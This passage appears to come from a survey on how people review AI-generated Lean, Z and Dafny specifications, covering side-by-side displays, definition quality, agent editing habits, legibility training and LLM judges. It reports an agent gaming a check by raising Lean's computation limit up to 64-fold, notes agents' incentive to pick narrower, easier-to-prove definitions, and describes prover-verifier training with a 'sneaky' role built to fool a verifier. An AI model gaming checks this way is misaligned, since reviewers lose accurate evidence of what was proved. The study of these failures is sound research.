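Side-by-Side Blueprint has seven status colours. Light green means that a declaration has no `sorry`, and dark green means that nothing it depends on has one either. Some labels that authors set by hand override the automatic ones, so an unfinished theorem that an author marks as ready for Mathlib would appear in blue instead of red. The tool also has badges that read "Verified", "In Progress" and "Not Started", according to *dress render*, another page of the documentation. A reader could easily take "Verified" beside an English sentence to mean that somebody has checked the sentence against the code. The documentation describes the tool as alpha software with known bugs.

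Vergo (2026), in *Discussion thread*, explained that each item in his design corresponds to exactly one Lean declaration. Yaël Dillies, another forum user, objected that in practice an item often corresponds to several declarations or to none. This can affect a review. For example, the OpenMath agent translated only part of Butcher's Definition 312A, and a one-to-one display would show the whole textbook definition next to a single finished declaration, without indicating that anything is missing.

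A blueprint can also differ from the paper it was supposed to follow. LeanTrail, the tool presented in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026), therefore starts from the original paper. For each definition and theorem, it finds likely matches in the Lean code and asks a language model whether they state the same thing. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete, and its result is not given to the model. The display shows both results, along with the matches the model rejected.

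In one example from Venturim and colleagues, a paper's theorem needs a single constant that works in every case, but the Lean version lets the constant depend on other quantities. This is the same fault as the swapped quantifiers in the definition of a power-bounded matrix, and a display that tracked only proof progress could not reveal it. LeanTrail labelled the match "partial". Across 98 items from three projects, its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about 92% of the time. Venturim and colleagues did not test whether people using the display caught more errors, and they recommend that a person confirm any item labelled "formalized" before relying on it.

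A display can also show too much. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes AI-assisted formalization of economics research, reports that the generated dashboard for one paper had hundreds of rows, too many for a human reviewer. The project put the statements for people to read in a separate file, limited to that paper's definitions and named results.

LeanTutor, a tool for mathematics students, hides the Lean code. *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, by Mehta, Lu and colleagues, describes a display with two panels. The left panel shows the student's own proof, often transcribed from handwriting, with feedback. The right panel shows an English back-translation of each step that the system formalized, so the student compares two English texts.

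The right-hand panel needs to show steps of a suitable size. In a test on 100 student proofs, a language model found a match among the Lean lemmas for 72% of the students' steps, and 79% of the lemmas matched something the student had written. When Mehta and colleagues instead used the smaller claims inside the Lean proofs, only about 40% had a match. A panel showing those claims would consist mostly of details the student never wrote.

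### A notation between English and code

Another approach is to write a single text that is precise enough for a machine and readable enough for a person. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) uses "natural_math", which is English with light mathematical notation. In its online bank example, a function B gives the balance of each account. To transfer an amount f from account a to account b, the program checks that B(a) − f ≥ 0. If so, it subtracts f from B(a) and adds f to B(b). Otherwise, it does nothing.

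A language model looks for ambiguities in the text, and a person resolves them. In the bank example, the model pointed out that a formula for the total money added up the accounts instead of their balances. It then proved that transfers never change the total, and generated the program. It also rewrote the specification in Z, where a named box called a schema holds the inputs and conditions of each operation. Farchi intends Z as an internal layer that helps the model divide up the problem, while people read and edit only the natural_math. He recommends producing the schemas before the code, although in this study they came afterwards.

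Farchi worked alone with ChatGPT on two simulations, a 106-line program for single transfers and a 265-line program that could also schedule them. The total stayed constant in every run he made. He judged the programs by their output and did not read the code line by line. Nobody proved that the code follows the specification. He had no comparison group, and he did not measure how well other people understood natural_math or how long they took to read it. The study shows that one person could work this way on a small problem, but not that natural_math is easier to review correctly than Z or Lean.

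### Reading a transfer clause by clause

One of the generated schemas contained a mistake that shows how to use a side-by-side display. In words, the requirement was:

> A transfer names a source user and one of that user's accounts, a destination user and one of that user's accounts, and an amount. If the source account holds enough money, the amount moves to the destination account. Otherwise nothing changes.

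Without the two lines that Farchi later added, and in a simplified layout, the schema for a successful transfer was:

```text
OneTimeTransfer
  srcU, dstU   : U       (the two users)
  srcAC, dstAC : AC      (the two accounts)
  f            : ℕ₁      (the amount, at least 1)

  balances srcAC ≥ f
  balances' = balances ⊕ { srcAC ↦ balances srcAC − f,
                           dstAC ↦ balances dstAC + f }
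```

`balances'` means the balances after the transfer, and `⊕` replaces the listed values and keeps the others. A reviewer who reads the schema from top to bottom will probably find it sensible. A safer method is to start from the requirement, look for the clause that expresses each part, and then check the definitions that clause uses.

| Part of the requirement | Clause | Definitions to check | Where to stop |
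|---|---|---|---|
| The source account belongs to the source user | None | None | Stop: nothing expresses this |
| The destination account belongs to the destination user | None | None | Stop: nothing expresses this |
| The source account holds enough money | `balances srcAC ≥ f` | `balances` | Carry on |
| The amount moves between the accounts | `balances' = …` | `balances`, `⊕` | Stop: could both accounts be the same? |
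| Otherwise nothing changes | A separate schema for failed transfers | `Ξ`, which means "no change" in Z | Carry on |

The first two stops are at the mistake Farchi found. The schema mentions the users but never connects them to the accounts, so it permits a transfer out of somebody else's account. The proof about the total could not reveal this, because such a transfer doesn't change the total. Farchi added the conditions `owner srcAC = srcU` and `owner dstAC = dstU`.

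The natural_math text already contained the ownership rule, so a reviewer who read only that text would have approved it. Farchi found the omission by reading the Z schemas, the layer he wants to keep hidden. If people are not going to read the schemas, something else has to check that they preserve all of the original text.

The published schema also has a problem that Farchi doesn't mention, which is that it doesn't require the two accounts to be different. If somebody transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account, the clause requires the new balance to be both 70 and 130. No outcome satisfies this, and the schema for failed transfers doesn't apply because the account has enough money. A program that calculated both new balances before storing either could create 30 units of money. Farchi's simulation chose accounts at random and the total never changed, so his program may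 well handle this case correctly. But the specification doesn't cover it, and neither do the five test conditions that the model proposed and Farchi judged sufficient.

A side-by-side display leaves an empty cell where part of a requirement has no matching clause, so the gap is easy to see. It helps less when every part has a matching clause but the specification is still wrong. To find that kind of error, the reviewer has to try an unusual case.

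### Who wrote the English?

Comparing the English with the Lean code is useful only if the English is independent evidence of what somebody wanted. Brasca, van de Meent and colleagues (2024) explained in a July forum discussion that people wrote the English proofs in blueprints, usually before the Lean code. Now an AI agent may write both. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which an agent writes the blueprint and is told to keep it consistent with the Lean code. The agent runs `checkdecls` as it works, but the text still sometimes becomes outdated.

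English that a model writes from the code can mislead in two ways. An accurate description of the faulty `IsPrime` will leave out the condition that a prime must be at least 2, so the panels will match and the reader will have no reason to suspect an error. An inaccurate description may include the condition because it is part of the usual definition of a prime, and a reader who trusts the description may not look at the code. The audit of M2F, which relied mostly on the system's own descriptions, had the first problem. The experiment with Python programmers and inexact comments suggests that the second is also a risk.

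A display should therefore include the original request or the source text, and clearly label any machine-written explanation. In Vergo, a mathematician can include the source text by pasting the wording of an existing paper into the annotations. In EconCSLib, summaries that a person has written or approved carry a label, and the system keeps them when it regenerates its tables.

### Do readers catch the mismatches?

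No published study appears to measure how many errors people catch, or how long they take, with blueprints, LeanArchitect or Side-by-Side Blueprint. The closest evidence comes from LeanSide, a related tool by the group behind LeanTutor. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) analysed sessions with 23 students on a university linear algebra course. Each student wrote proofs, clicked on the steps and read English back-translations of the Lean versions. The model that wrote the translations was not given the student's proof, so it couldn't copy the student's words.

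After each round of feedback, the researchers asked the students whether the translations matched what they had meant, and compared their answers with expert judgments. The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. This is far better than the Python programmers did with incorrect assertions. But the students checked their own ideas, one short step at a time and in English, with a researcher prompting them. The study also had only 40 unfaithful steps and no comparison group using a different display. Someone reviewing an agent's work on another person's requirement would probably do worse.

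The display also drew attention away from some errors. LeanSide marks a step green when Lean has proved the translated step, even if the translation differs from what the student wrote. Students looked first at steps with error messages and sometimes missed altered steps that had turned green. Guo and colleagues describe three such cases, all of which led to wasted work. The system altered about 2% of the students' correct steps but nearly a fifth of their incorrect ones, often because it fixed a small mistake to make the Lean code compile. A green mark could therefore hide a student's mistake. Students had to confirm before submitting that every translation was what they meant, but they usually left this until the end.

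None of the 23 participants knew Lean well. After a five-minute introduction, 20 of them said that reading the Lean code gave them no further information that they needed. One of the other three learned from a comment in the code that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, which the English panel had not made clear.

Studies in neighbouring fields do not settle whether side-by-side displays help reviewers catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed the work of computer-using agents missed small but important errors. *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026) timed six verification experts using a new display that shows proof goals inside the source code, but it did not test whether they could spot a wrong specification. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) acknowledges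 that its data cannot show whether users notice when a model writes a query that runs but returns the wrong answer. It proposes planting such errors and counting how many of them users catch. Researchers could run the same experiment on Lean displays by having reviewers judge the same faulty statements with and without the English panel, then comparing the errors they caught and the time they took.

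## What makes a generated definition easy or hard to read?

A definition can be correct, readable or reusable without being the other two, and the kernel checks none of these properties. A definition is correct if it means what its author intended. It is readable if a reviewer can work out what it means and would notice a mistake. It is reusable if other people can build on it without first translating it into other terms.

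### One concept, defined twice

A sequence of real numbers converges if its terms get as close as you like to some limit and stay there. In Lean, an author could define this with Mathlib's own notions, or with a new structure, which is a type that bundles objects and assumptions under one name:

```lean
def Converges (a : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ L : ℝ, Filter.Tendsto a Filter.atTop (nhds L)

structure ConvergentSeq where
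  a : ℕ → ℝ
  limit : ℝ
  close : ∀ n : ℕ, |a n - limit| ≤ 1 / (n + 1)
```

The first definition is short, but the reader has to know three Mathlib names. `atTop` means "for all large enough n", `nhds L` means "near L", and `Tendsto` combines them to mean that the terms eventually stay inside any region around L, however small. Many people have reviewed and used these notions, so the reader only has to check that they are the right ones. That check still takes care, because writing `atBot` instead of `atTop` would make every sequence count as convergent. `atBot` is about the smallest values of n, so the definition would only require the first term to be near L, and L could be the first term itself.

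The structure looks easier to read because it uses school notation, but its condition `close` is much stronger than convergence. Each member consists of a sequence, a number called `limit` and a proof of `close`, which requires the term numbered n to be within 1/(n + 1) of the limit. The sequence 5, 0, 0, 0, … converges to 0 but fails this condition, because its first term (n = 0) is 5 away from the limit and `close` allows only 1. The reader also has to check that the division doesn't round down (it doesn't, because the left-hand side is a real number) and that at least one sequence meets all the conditions, because otherwise every theorem about the structure's members would be vacuous.

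The extra assumption is hardest to see in the theorems that depend on it. Here are two, with their proofs left blank:

```lean
theorem bounded₁ (a : ℕ → ℝ) (h : Converges a) :
    ∃ C, ∀ n, |a n| ≤ C := sorry
theorem bounded₂ (s : ConvergentSeq) :
    ∃ C, ∀ n, |s.a n| ≤ C := sorry
```

A quick reader would take both to mean that every convergent sequence is bounded. The second covers only sequences that converge at the required speed, but the speed requirement does not appear in its statement. It is also easier to prove, because `close` immediately gives the bound |limit| + 1, so an agent that aims only to finish the proof has a reason to choose the structure.

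An author could also write out the textbook definition:

```lean
def ConvergesEps (a : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ L : ℝ, ∀ ε > 0, ∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, |a n - L| < ε
```

This is correct, and anyone who has taken a first course in analysis can read it. But Mathlib states its theorems about limits in terms of `Tendsto`, so they don't apply to `ConvergesEps` directly. The author can solve this by proving that the textbook definition and `Converges` always agree. The proof is short, since Mathlib already contains nearly the same equivalence. A reviewer can then read the textbook version while other authors use the library version, and the kernel guarantees that the two match. A similar proof for `ConvergentSeq` would fail at 5, 0, 0, 0, …

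| Definition | Correct? | Readable? | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Converges` | Yes | To people who know Mathlib's terms | Yes |
| `ConvergentSeq` | No, too narrow | Looks easy, but the extra condition is easy to miss | No |
| `ConvergesEps` | Yes | To most mathematicians | After a proof links it to Mathlib |

### An expert review of 5,000 lines

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, describe a project on Grothendieck's vanishing theorem in which the main statement was sound but the generated definitions were poor. The theorem is about sheaf cohomology, which attaches to a space a series of groups that measure how far local information fails to fit together across all of it. The theorem states that, for a broad class of spaces, all the groups beyond the space's dimension are trivial.

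Ilin and Nugent wrote the theorem's Lean statement by hand and used only Mathlib's definitions, so the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial with definitions of its own. They gave Claude Code an excerpt from Robin Hartshorne's textbook and told it to follow the proof there. After nine active days in March and April 2026, they had about 5,000 lines of Lean with no `sorry`. Reviewers need to check only the theorem statement, so the agent's definitions matter just to someone who wants to use the code for other theorems.

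One of the two researchers, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code. The proof had the expected overall structure, which Ilin and Nugent call remarkable. Most of the faults were in the surrounding code. The definitions were the worst part, but file names were also confusing, lemmas covered only the exact case the proof needed, and proofs repeatedly unfolded definitions instead of using general facts about them.

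| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Needless wrapper | A new name for "n is less than the dimension of X" | Automatic tactics no longer recognise the inequality |
| Name taken from one use | `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, which has nothing to do with cohomology or filtered colimits | The reader expects a different object |
| Duplicate | `sheafH0EquivSections` and `sheafH0NatIsoSections` | The reader has to discover that they are essentially the same |
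| Too specific | Finitely generated subsheaves, defined only for abelian groups | Someone who needs them for rings has to start again |
| Closed to automation | A notion of height declared with `def` instead of `abbrev` | Mathlib's theorems about height don't apply until someone unfolds it |

The last fault is a poor choice between the keywords `abbrev` and `def`. Lean's automation unfolds an `abbrev` but generally treats a `def` as a new object, so the choice affects how easily people can use the definition but not what it means.

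The expert judged that the agent had done exactly one of its 62 definitions properly. That definition, `TopCat.closedIncl`, describes how a closed set sits inside a larger space. Mathlib already had the same construction for open sets, and the agent probably copied the pattern. The name describes the object, and the lemmas around it let later proofs use it without unfolding it.

### What the agents could repair

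Ilin and Nugent turned the review into a checklist, and Claude and Codex worked through it for about two weeks. The same expert then reviewed the result.

The agents did well on requests with a clear test of completion. They renamed files and made every specific change the review requested to a theorem. They removed from several lemmas the unnecessary assumption that a short exact sequence (a standard way of linking three objects) came from one particular construction. Where the first version proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0" but "x = y" was true, they proved the stronger statement, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code. When asked to find similar cases themselves, they made only a few artificial changes.

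The definitions did not noticeably improve. The review had also asked for an API for cohomology, a set of basic lemmas that lets people use the concept without knowing how its definition works. The agents collected the facts about cohomology in one file, which made the later files much cleaner. But they added a new lemma whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines of mostly very specific results. They wrote a much better API for the dimension of a space, which has a simpler definition.

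Ilin and Nugent explain the difference by arguing that a program can check whether an old name has been removed, while the quality of a definition depends on developments that nobody has written yet. They recommend that experts spend their time on definitions, theorem statements and overall organisation, and leave narrow repairs to agents.

In an earlier episode, an agent satisfied a check in a way that made the code worse. Lean stops when a step uses too much computation, so the agent raised the limit, in some cases to 64 times the default. When one of the researchers insisted on the default, the number of unfinished proofs rose from 3 to 24. The agent recovered partly by splitting long proofs into named lemmas, which also made the proofs easier to follow.

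This is one project with one reviewer, who was also an author of the study and knew which version came second. "Done properly" means up to Mathlib's standard, which is demanding. Ilin and Nugent accept that a large collection of narrow lemmas could still be useful where agents do the searching. They also attribute the result to models without "a sophisticated harness", so more elaborate systems might do better. But the reviewer gave specific reasons and examples, many of which are easy to verify. For instance, `familyMap f` is another name for `Sigma.desc f` and is only one character shorter.

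### What agents choose to change

The Grothendieck agents had instructions about what to fix, but Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, studied what agents work on when they can choose. They took nine public Lean projects with more than 6,000 commits (saved sets of changes), including projects on Fermat's Last Theorem, sphere packing and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. For each commit they used, they restored the project to the state just before it, hid everything later and asked an agent to "take the next step". They tested Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.2 and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared the agents' changes with what the human author did next.

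Gyevnár and DeDeo recorded several features of every declaration before the change: its length, whether it contained a `sorry`, whether someone had modified it before, and its distance from the project's most basic declarations and from its main theorems. They also measured how surprising its text was to a language model trained on Lean. For a stretch of k tokens (words or parts of words), the surprise is

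S = −(1/k) Σ log P(tᵢ | all earlier tokens),

so it is high when the model finds the text improbable. They calculated this separately for the statement and the body. A logistic regression then predicted, from all these features, whether a person or an agent would modify a given declaration. A "preference" in this study therefore means that someone modified declarations with a certain feature more often than the other features would predict.

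| | Human | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifications to declarations with a `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Median characters changed per modification | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Edited declarations with no link to another edited in the same commit | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Declarations removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

The agents mostly filled marked gaps with large, separate blocks of text, while people made small changes to connected parts of a project. People also tended to work on long declarations. This tendency was much weaker in Claude and Gemini, and Codex slightly avoided long declarations. The agents favoured declarations near the bottom or the top of the dependency graph over those a few steps in, where Gyevnár and DeDeo expect a proof's main ideas to be. The agents also avoided declarations with unusual statements.

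If this pattern holds in ordinary use, an agent on its own will seldom tidy up the intermediate definitions that make a project hard to read. That fits the Grothendieck case, where agents could delete a wrapper on request but didn't find the other problems themselves. The agents may also have filled many gaps too early. People later changed the statements of between 25% and 48% of the unfinished declarations an agent chose, depending on the agent. An early proof could therefore prove a statement that people would later replace, although some of the changes may have been minor.

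The agents tended to edit declarations with surprising bodies and made them more predictable, while human changes left average predictability almost the same. The agents' edits had the same effect on bodies without a `sorry`, so filling gaps doesn't fully explain it. Gyevnár and DeDeo worry that this effect will make mathematics more uniform. Reviewers might find conventional code easier to read, but the study didn't test readability.

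The table exaggerates how much people delete, because the study counts a renamed declaration as one removal and one addition. Moving a declaration to another file probably counts the same way, since the file name is part of the declaration's identity. Renaming and moving are still useful tidying that the agents rarely did. The vague prompt matters more than this counting problem. A `sorry` is the clearest sign of unfinished work in a Lean project, so an agent that knows nothing else about its user's plans can reasonably start there. A different prompt might produce different choices.

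Gyevnár and DeDeo acknowledge other limits. Their analysis is correlational. They read the dependencies from the text instead of Lean's expanded version, treated up to 61 contributors as one average human, and left out commits that merged separate lines of work. The agents may also have seen the projects' later history in training, but this would probably have made their choices more like the human ones.

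### How people work with generated Lean

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports on how people used AI tools in 2025, before coding agents became popular. Seven people who knew at least some Lean each formalized six problems and their proofs, three with AI tools and three without. Access to the tools raised the probability of getting both the statement and the proof right by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 10 to 50). It had no significant effect on time, but the interval ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so a large effect in either direction is possible.

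Five of the seven participants wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. They often rejected suggestions after reading them. Another participant used nine tools, and on one problem deleted most of the generated code and wrote a much simpler proof almost unaided. The seventh had little experience of Lean and relied heavily on chatbots, in one five-minute stretch asking for code eight times and accepting seven of the answers outright. This was the only problem the participant solved. The resulting formalization was correct but took about three times as long as average, and the participant apologised in a comment in the file for how ugly it was.

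The experiment had too few participants to show which way of working is best. The heavy user's poor results could come from inexperience as easily as from reliance on AI. Collins and colleagues also surveyed 31 people with some experience of formalization. Two thirds of those who answered the question about future workflows wanted to use AI but keep high-level creative or strategic control. Some respondents complained that generated code didn't match their style, and several participants in the experiment cared about style too.

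People working with agents can still have a lot to decide. *EconCSLib* includes an account of about 30 sessions with more than 2,000 user prompts, which Codex first drafted from its own logs. It identifies turning a paper's mathematics into formal statements as a step where human involvement is especially important. The participants in the 2025 experiment were writing short proofs themselves, so they could throw away code they disliked. Someone who receives thousands of finished lines has less opportunity to do that.

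### Training models to write for a reader

Developers could also train models to produce output that people find easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), on English solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with no formal code. They called a solution legible if people accept it when it is correct and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong solutions.

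"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" describes training a large model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, the model was rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, scored as likely to be correct. In the "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored the same way. The verifier was retrained between rounds to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately.

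But the legible model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided most of this loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a model trained in roughly the older way. These were again informal solutions, though, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten ones easier to check.

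With formal code, researchers have mostly trained models to shorten proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) started from machine-written proofs, including one of 4,357 lines for a single competition problem. It repeatedly proposed shorter versions and kept the shortest that Lean accepted. This shortened proofs by an average of 87% on one standard benchmark and 57% on another. Many of the shorter proofs also ran faster.

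A shorter proof isn't always clearer. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) show a proof that handles two directions of an argument separately, and a shortened version that leaves almost everything to two automatic tactics. Lean accepts both, but a reader learns much less from the short one about why the theorem is true. They also trained models to divide proofs into smaller parts and to name fewer outside lemmas. They describe these two measures and length as proxies, and did not ask library maintainers which versions they preferred. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* reports that counting lines helped agents remove redundant code but was a poor guide to the quality of the code. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports no obvious improvement from an attempt to reward proof quality directly, through measures such as the number of steps.

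More recent systems add practical goals. *Lean Refactor* (2026) lets users trade length against checking time and compatibility with different versions of Lean, and *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) pursues the same goals on 60 test tasks. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training in which an audit of the submitted code can override the verifier's result, but the audit is meant to catch cheating.

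All the proof-shortening systems keep the theorem's statement fixed and rewrite only its proof. This can help people learn from a proof or maintain it, but it doesn't improve the definitions in a review set. No published work appears to train models to write definitions that people judge more accurately. Kirchner's method might carry over, with a model writing correct definitions in one role and subtly wrong ones in the other. It would be hard to decide which definitions to reward, though. A program can check the answer to a grade-school math problem against a stored number, but most new definitions have no stored answer, so someone would have to read them.

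## Can another model do part of the reading?

Language models can compare a formal statement with the original request, as in the audit of OpenMath. A reviewer could have a model check every statement and then read only the ones it flags. However, the model may miss some wrong statements, and any correct ones it flags by mistake add to the reviewer's reading.

The simplest method is to show the model the requirement and the specification and ask whether they agree. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that seeing the requirement biases the model's answer. A model that has read a request to sort a list, for example, already assumes that the specification is about sorting and tends to approve it. The claimcheck tool therefore uses back-translation, as the OpenMath audit did in its second comparison.

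### An array that loses the wrong end

Suppose that the requirement is to remove the front element from an array xs and return the result as ys. The formal text is a Dafny contract, which consists of a method's `requires` and `ensures` clauses without its code. With the variables renamed, it is:

```dafny
method remove_front(xs: array<int>) returns (ys: array<int>)
  requires xs.Length > 0
  ensures xs[0..xs.Length - 1] == ys[..]
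```

In Dafny, positions start at 0, and `xs[i..j]` runs from position i up to but not including position j. For the array [7, 8, 9], the contract therefore requires [7, 8], but the right answer is [8, 9]. The correct clause would use `xs[1..]`. Dafny can't detect the mistake, because a program that drops the last element satisfies this contract.

The tool makes two separate calls to a model:

1. The describer, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, receives the contract and any context needed to read it. It writes that the method returns all the elements except the last one.
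2. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the requirement and this description, but not the contract. It replies that the two disagree, because the requirement removes the first element and the description removes the last.

The method name, `remove_front`, gives the describer a hint about the intended behavior, but it still described the clause correctly. A more suggestive name could mislead it. A faulty definition that it doesn't see could also mislead it, so it needs the whole review set.

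### Edits that change nothing

To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle, 656 in Rocq and 362 in Dafny. The Dafny pairs come from short textbook programs and the others from the competition problems in PutnamBench. Many of the wrong pairs were made by deliberately altering a correct one. In Lean, for example, a program negated the theorem, changed a number, replaced "for all" with "there exists", or swapped < and ≤. All 182 wrong Dafny pairs still pass the verifier.

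If every edited statement in a benchmark like this were wrong, a judge could score well by noticing that something looks edited, without understanding what it means. About a third of the pairs (1,029) are therefore harmless rewrites, which a judge that flags every odd-looking statement will get wrong. Some replace a claim P with "true and P" or "not not P", and in Dafny some merge two guarantees into one. For Dafny and Lean, the tools themselves proved each rewrite equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules of logic that preserve the meaning of any statement.

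The score is macro recall, the average of the percentage of right statements the judge accepts and the percentage of wrong ones it rejects. Guessing gives about 50. The table compares claimcheck with two baselines, each of which shows the same judge both texts in a single call. The second baseline also gives the judge claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of error.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
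|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second baseline is the fair comparison because it has the same information, and claimcheck beats it by 4.2 to 6.0 points. Most of that gain comes from accepting more of the correct statements. On Lean, claimcheck was worse at catching wrong statements, with 88.4% against 95.9% for the single call with the list. The averages imply that claimcheck accepted about 87.4% of the correct Lean statements, compared with about 70.5% for the single call. Macro recall treats missed errors and false alarms as equally bad, but a reviewer may consider one worse than the other.

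### Which parts of the tool matter

Amster and colleagues also changed one part of the tool at a time. When the describer could see the requirement, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of wrong statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. One would expect both drops if the description had started to echo the requirement.

Giving the judge the formal text as well as the description lowered its score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, because it rejected more of the correct statements. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq it must also have caught somewhat more of the wrong ones, since its average fell by less than the false alarms alone would explain. Removing the description from this version lowered the score by another 2.8 to 6.0 points, to below that of the single call with the list. Leaving some of the harmless rewrites off the list changed the score by less than a point, so the judge wasn't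 simply looking up answers in the list.

The gain shrinks as the judge gets stronger. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges, but only with the version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formal text. These are the scores on Lean:

| Judge | Single call | Single call with the list | claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |
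| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

The description made a very large difference for the two weakest judges and almost none for Gemini. A single question to Gemini beat the best version of claimcheck with Sonnet, so anyone who can afford the stronger judge should probably start there. The fully separated version was better with Sonnet and might still help Gemini a little, but nobody has reported testing that.

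### How many statements are left to read?

Macro recall doesn't directly tell a reviewer how much work remains. Suppose that a project has N statements and a share e of them are wrong. With claimcheck's results on Lean, the expected numbers are:

flagged = N × [0.884e + 0.126(1 − e)]

missed = N × 0.116e

If 50 of 1,000 statements are wrong, the tool flags about 44 of them along with 120 correct ones. A person then reads 164 statements instead of 1,000, and about 6 errors go unflagged. These numbers depend heavily on how often the author makes mistakes.

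| Wrong statements in 1,000 | Flagged | Wrong ones among the flagged | Wrong ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 164 | 44 | 6 |
| 200 | 278 | 177 | 23 |
| 400 | 429 | 354 | 46 |

The last row is close to the 42% of OpenMath's statements that an automated audit called divergent. A person would still read fewer than half of the statements, but 46 errors would pass, which is hardly acceptable in a library that others rely on. In the first row, nearly everything passes safely, but more than nine in ten flags are false alarms, and a reader who sees that many may stop taking them seriously.

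By the same calculation, with 50 wrong statements, the single call with the list flags about 328 statements and misses about 2 wrong ones. Compared with that, claimcheck halves the reading but lets through almost three times as many errors. A team checking a cryptographic library might well prefer the single call, despite its lower score. For Gemini, the published table gives only the average. If it were equally good at both tasks, at 95.6%, it would flag about 90 statements and miss about 2 wrong ones.

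This assumes that a person recognises every error among the flagged statements. The Python programmers in the earlier experiment recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions. At that rate, the reader would miss about 22 of the 44 flagged errors, in addition to the 6 that the tool missed. The tool identifies the suspected discrepancy, which ought to help, but Amster and colleagues didn't test it with human reviewers.

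### Artificial errors and real ones

The benchmark's errors are mostly artificial, so the workload figures could be too optimistic. Negated theorems make up 44% of the wrong statements in Lean and at least 83% of those in Isabelle and Rocq. Amster and colleagues call negation the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch. Real mistakes are often less obvious, like the incomplete translation of Butcher's Definition 312A. Each pair also contains only one short statement or contract, while a generated theorem may depend on many layers of definitions.

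Mistakes that models made themselves provide a better test. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had models write specifications for programming-contest problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and ran the specifications on test cases. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it accepted 49 of the 191 that failed the tests and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 statements were wrong, the judge would reject about 111 for a person to read and accept about 13 of the wrong ones. It missed more than twice the share of errors that claimcheck missed on Lean, although the judge and the language were different and it judged specifications directly instead of using back-translation.

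An earlier comparison favoured the direct method. According to Amster and colleagues, the team behind a system called Mathesis tested both methods on Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. Back-translation scored 0.65 and the direct judge 0.85 on F1, a common measure of accuracy. That test used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, and included no harmless rewrites, so it doesn't contradict the newer result. But it leaves the advantage of back-translation unproven on real mistakes in Lean.

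### Judges compared with people

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, compared direct judges with human reviewers on real translations. They had several systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Human reviewers then used the same scale in three audits.

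| What people reviewed | Reviewers | Acceptances confirmed | Rejections confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of translations that the rule accepted, by an agent using GPT-5.2 | One expert | 67 of 70 | Not tested |
| All the agent's compiling translations that the rule rejected | Majority of three | Not tested | 54 of 67 |
| Translations of a random sample of statements by the prover Aristotle | Majority of three | 44 of 46 | 10 of 13 |

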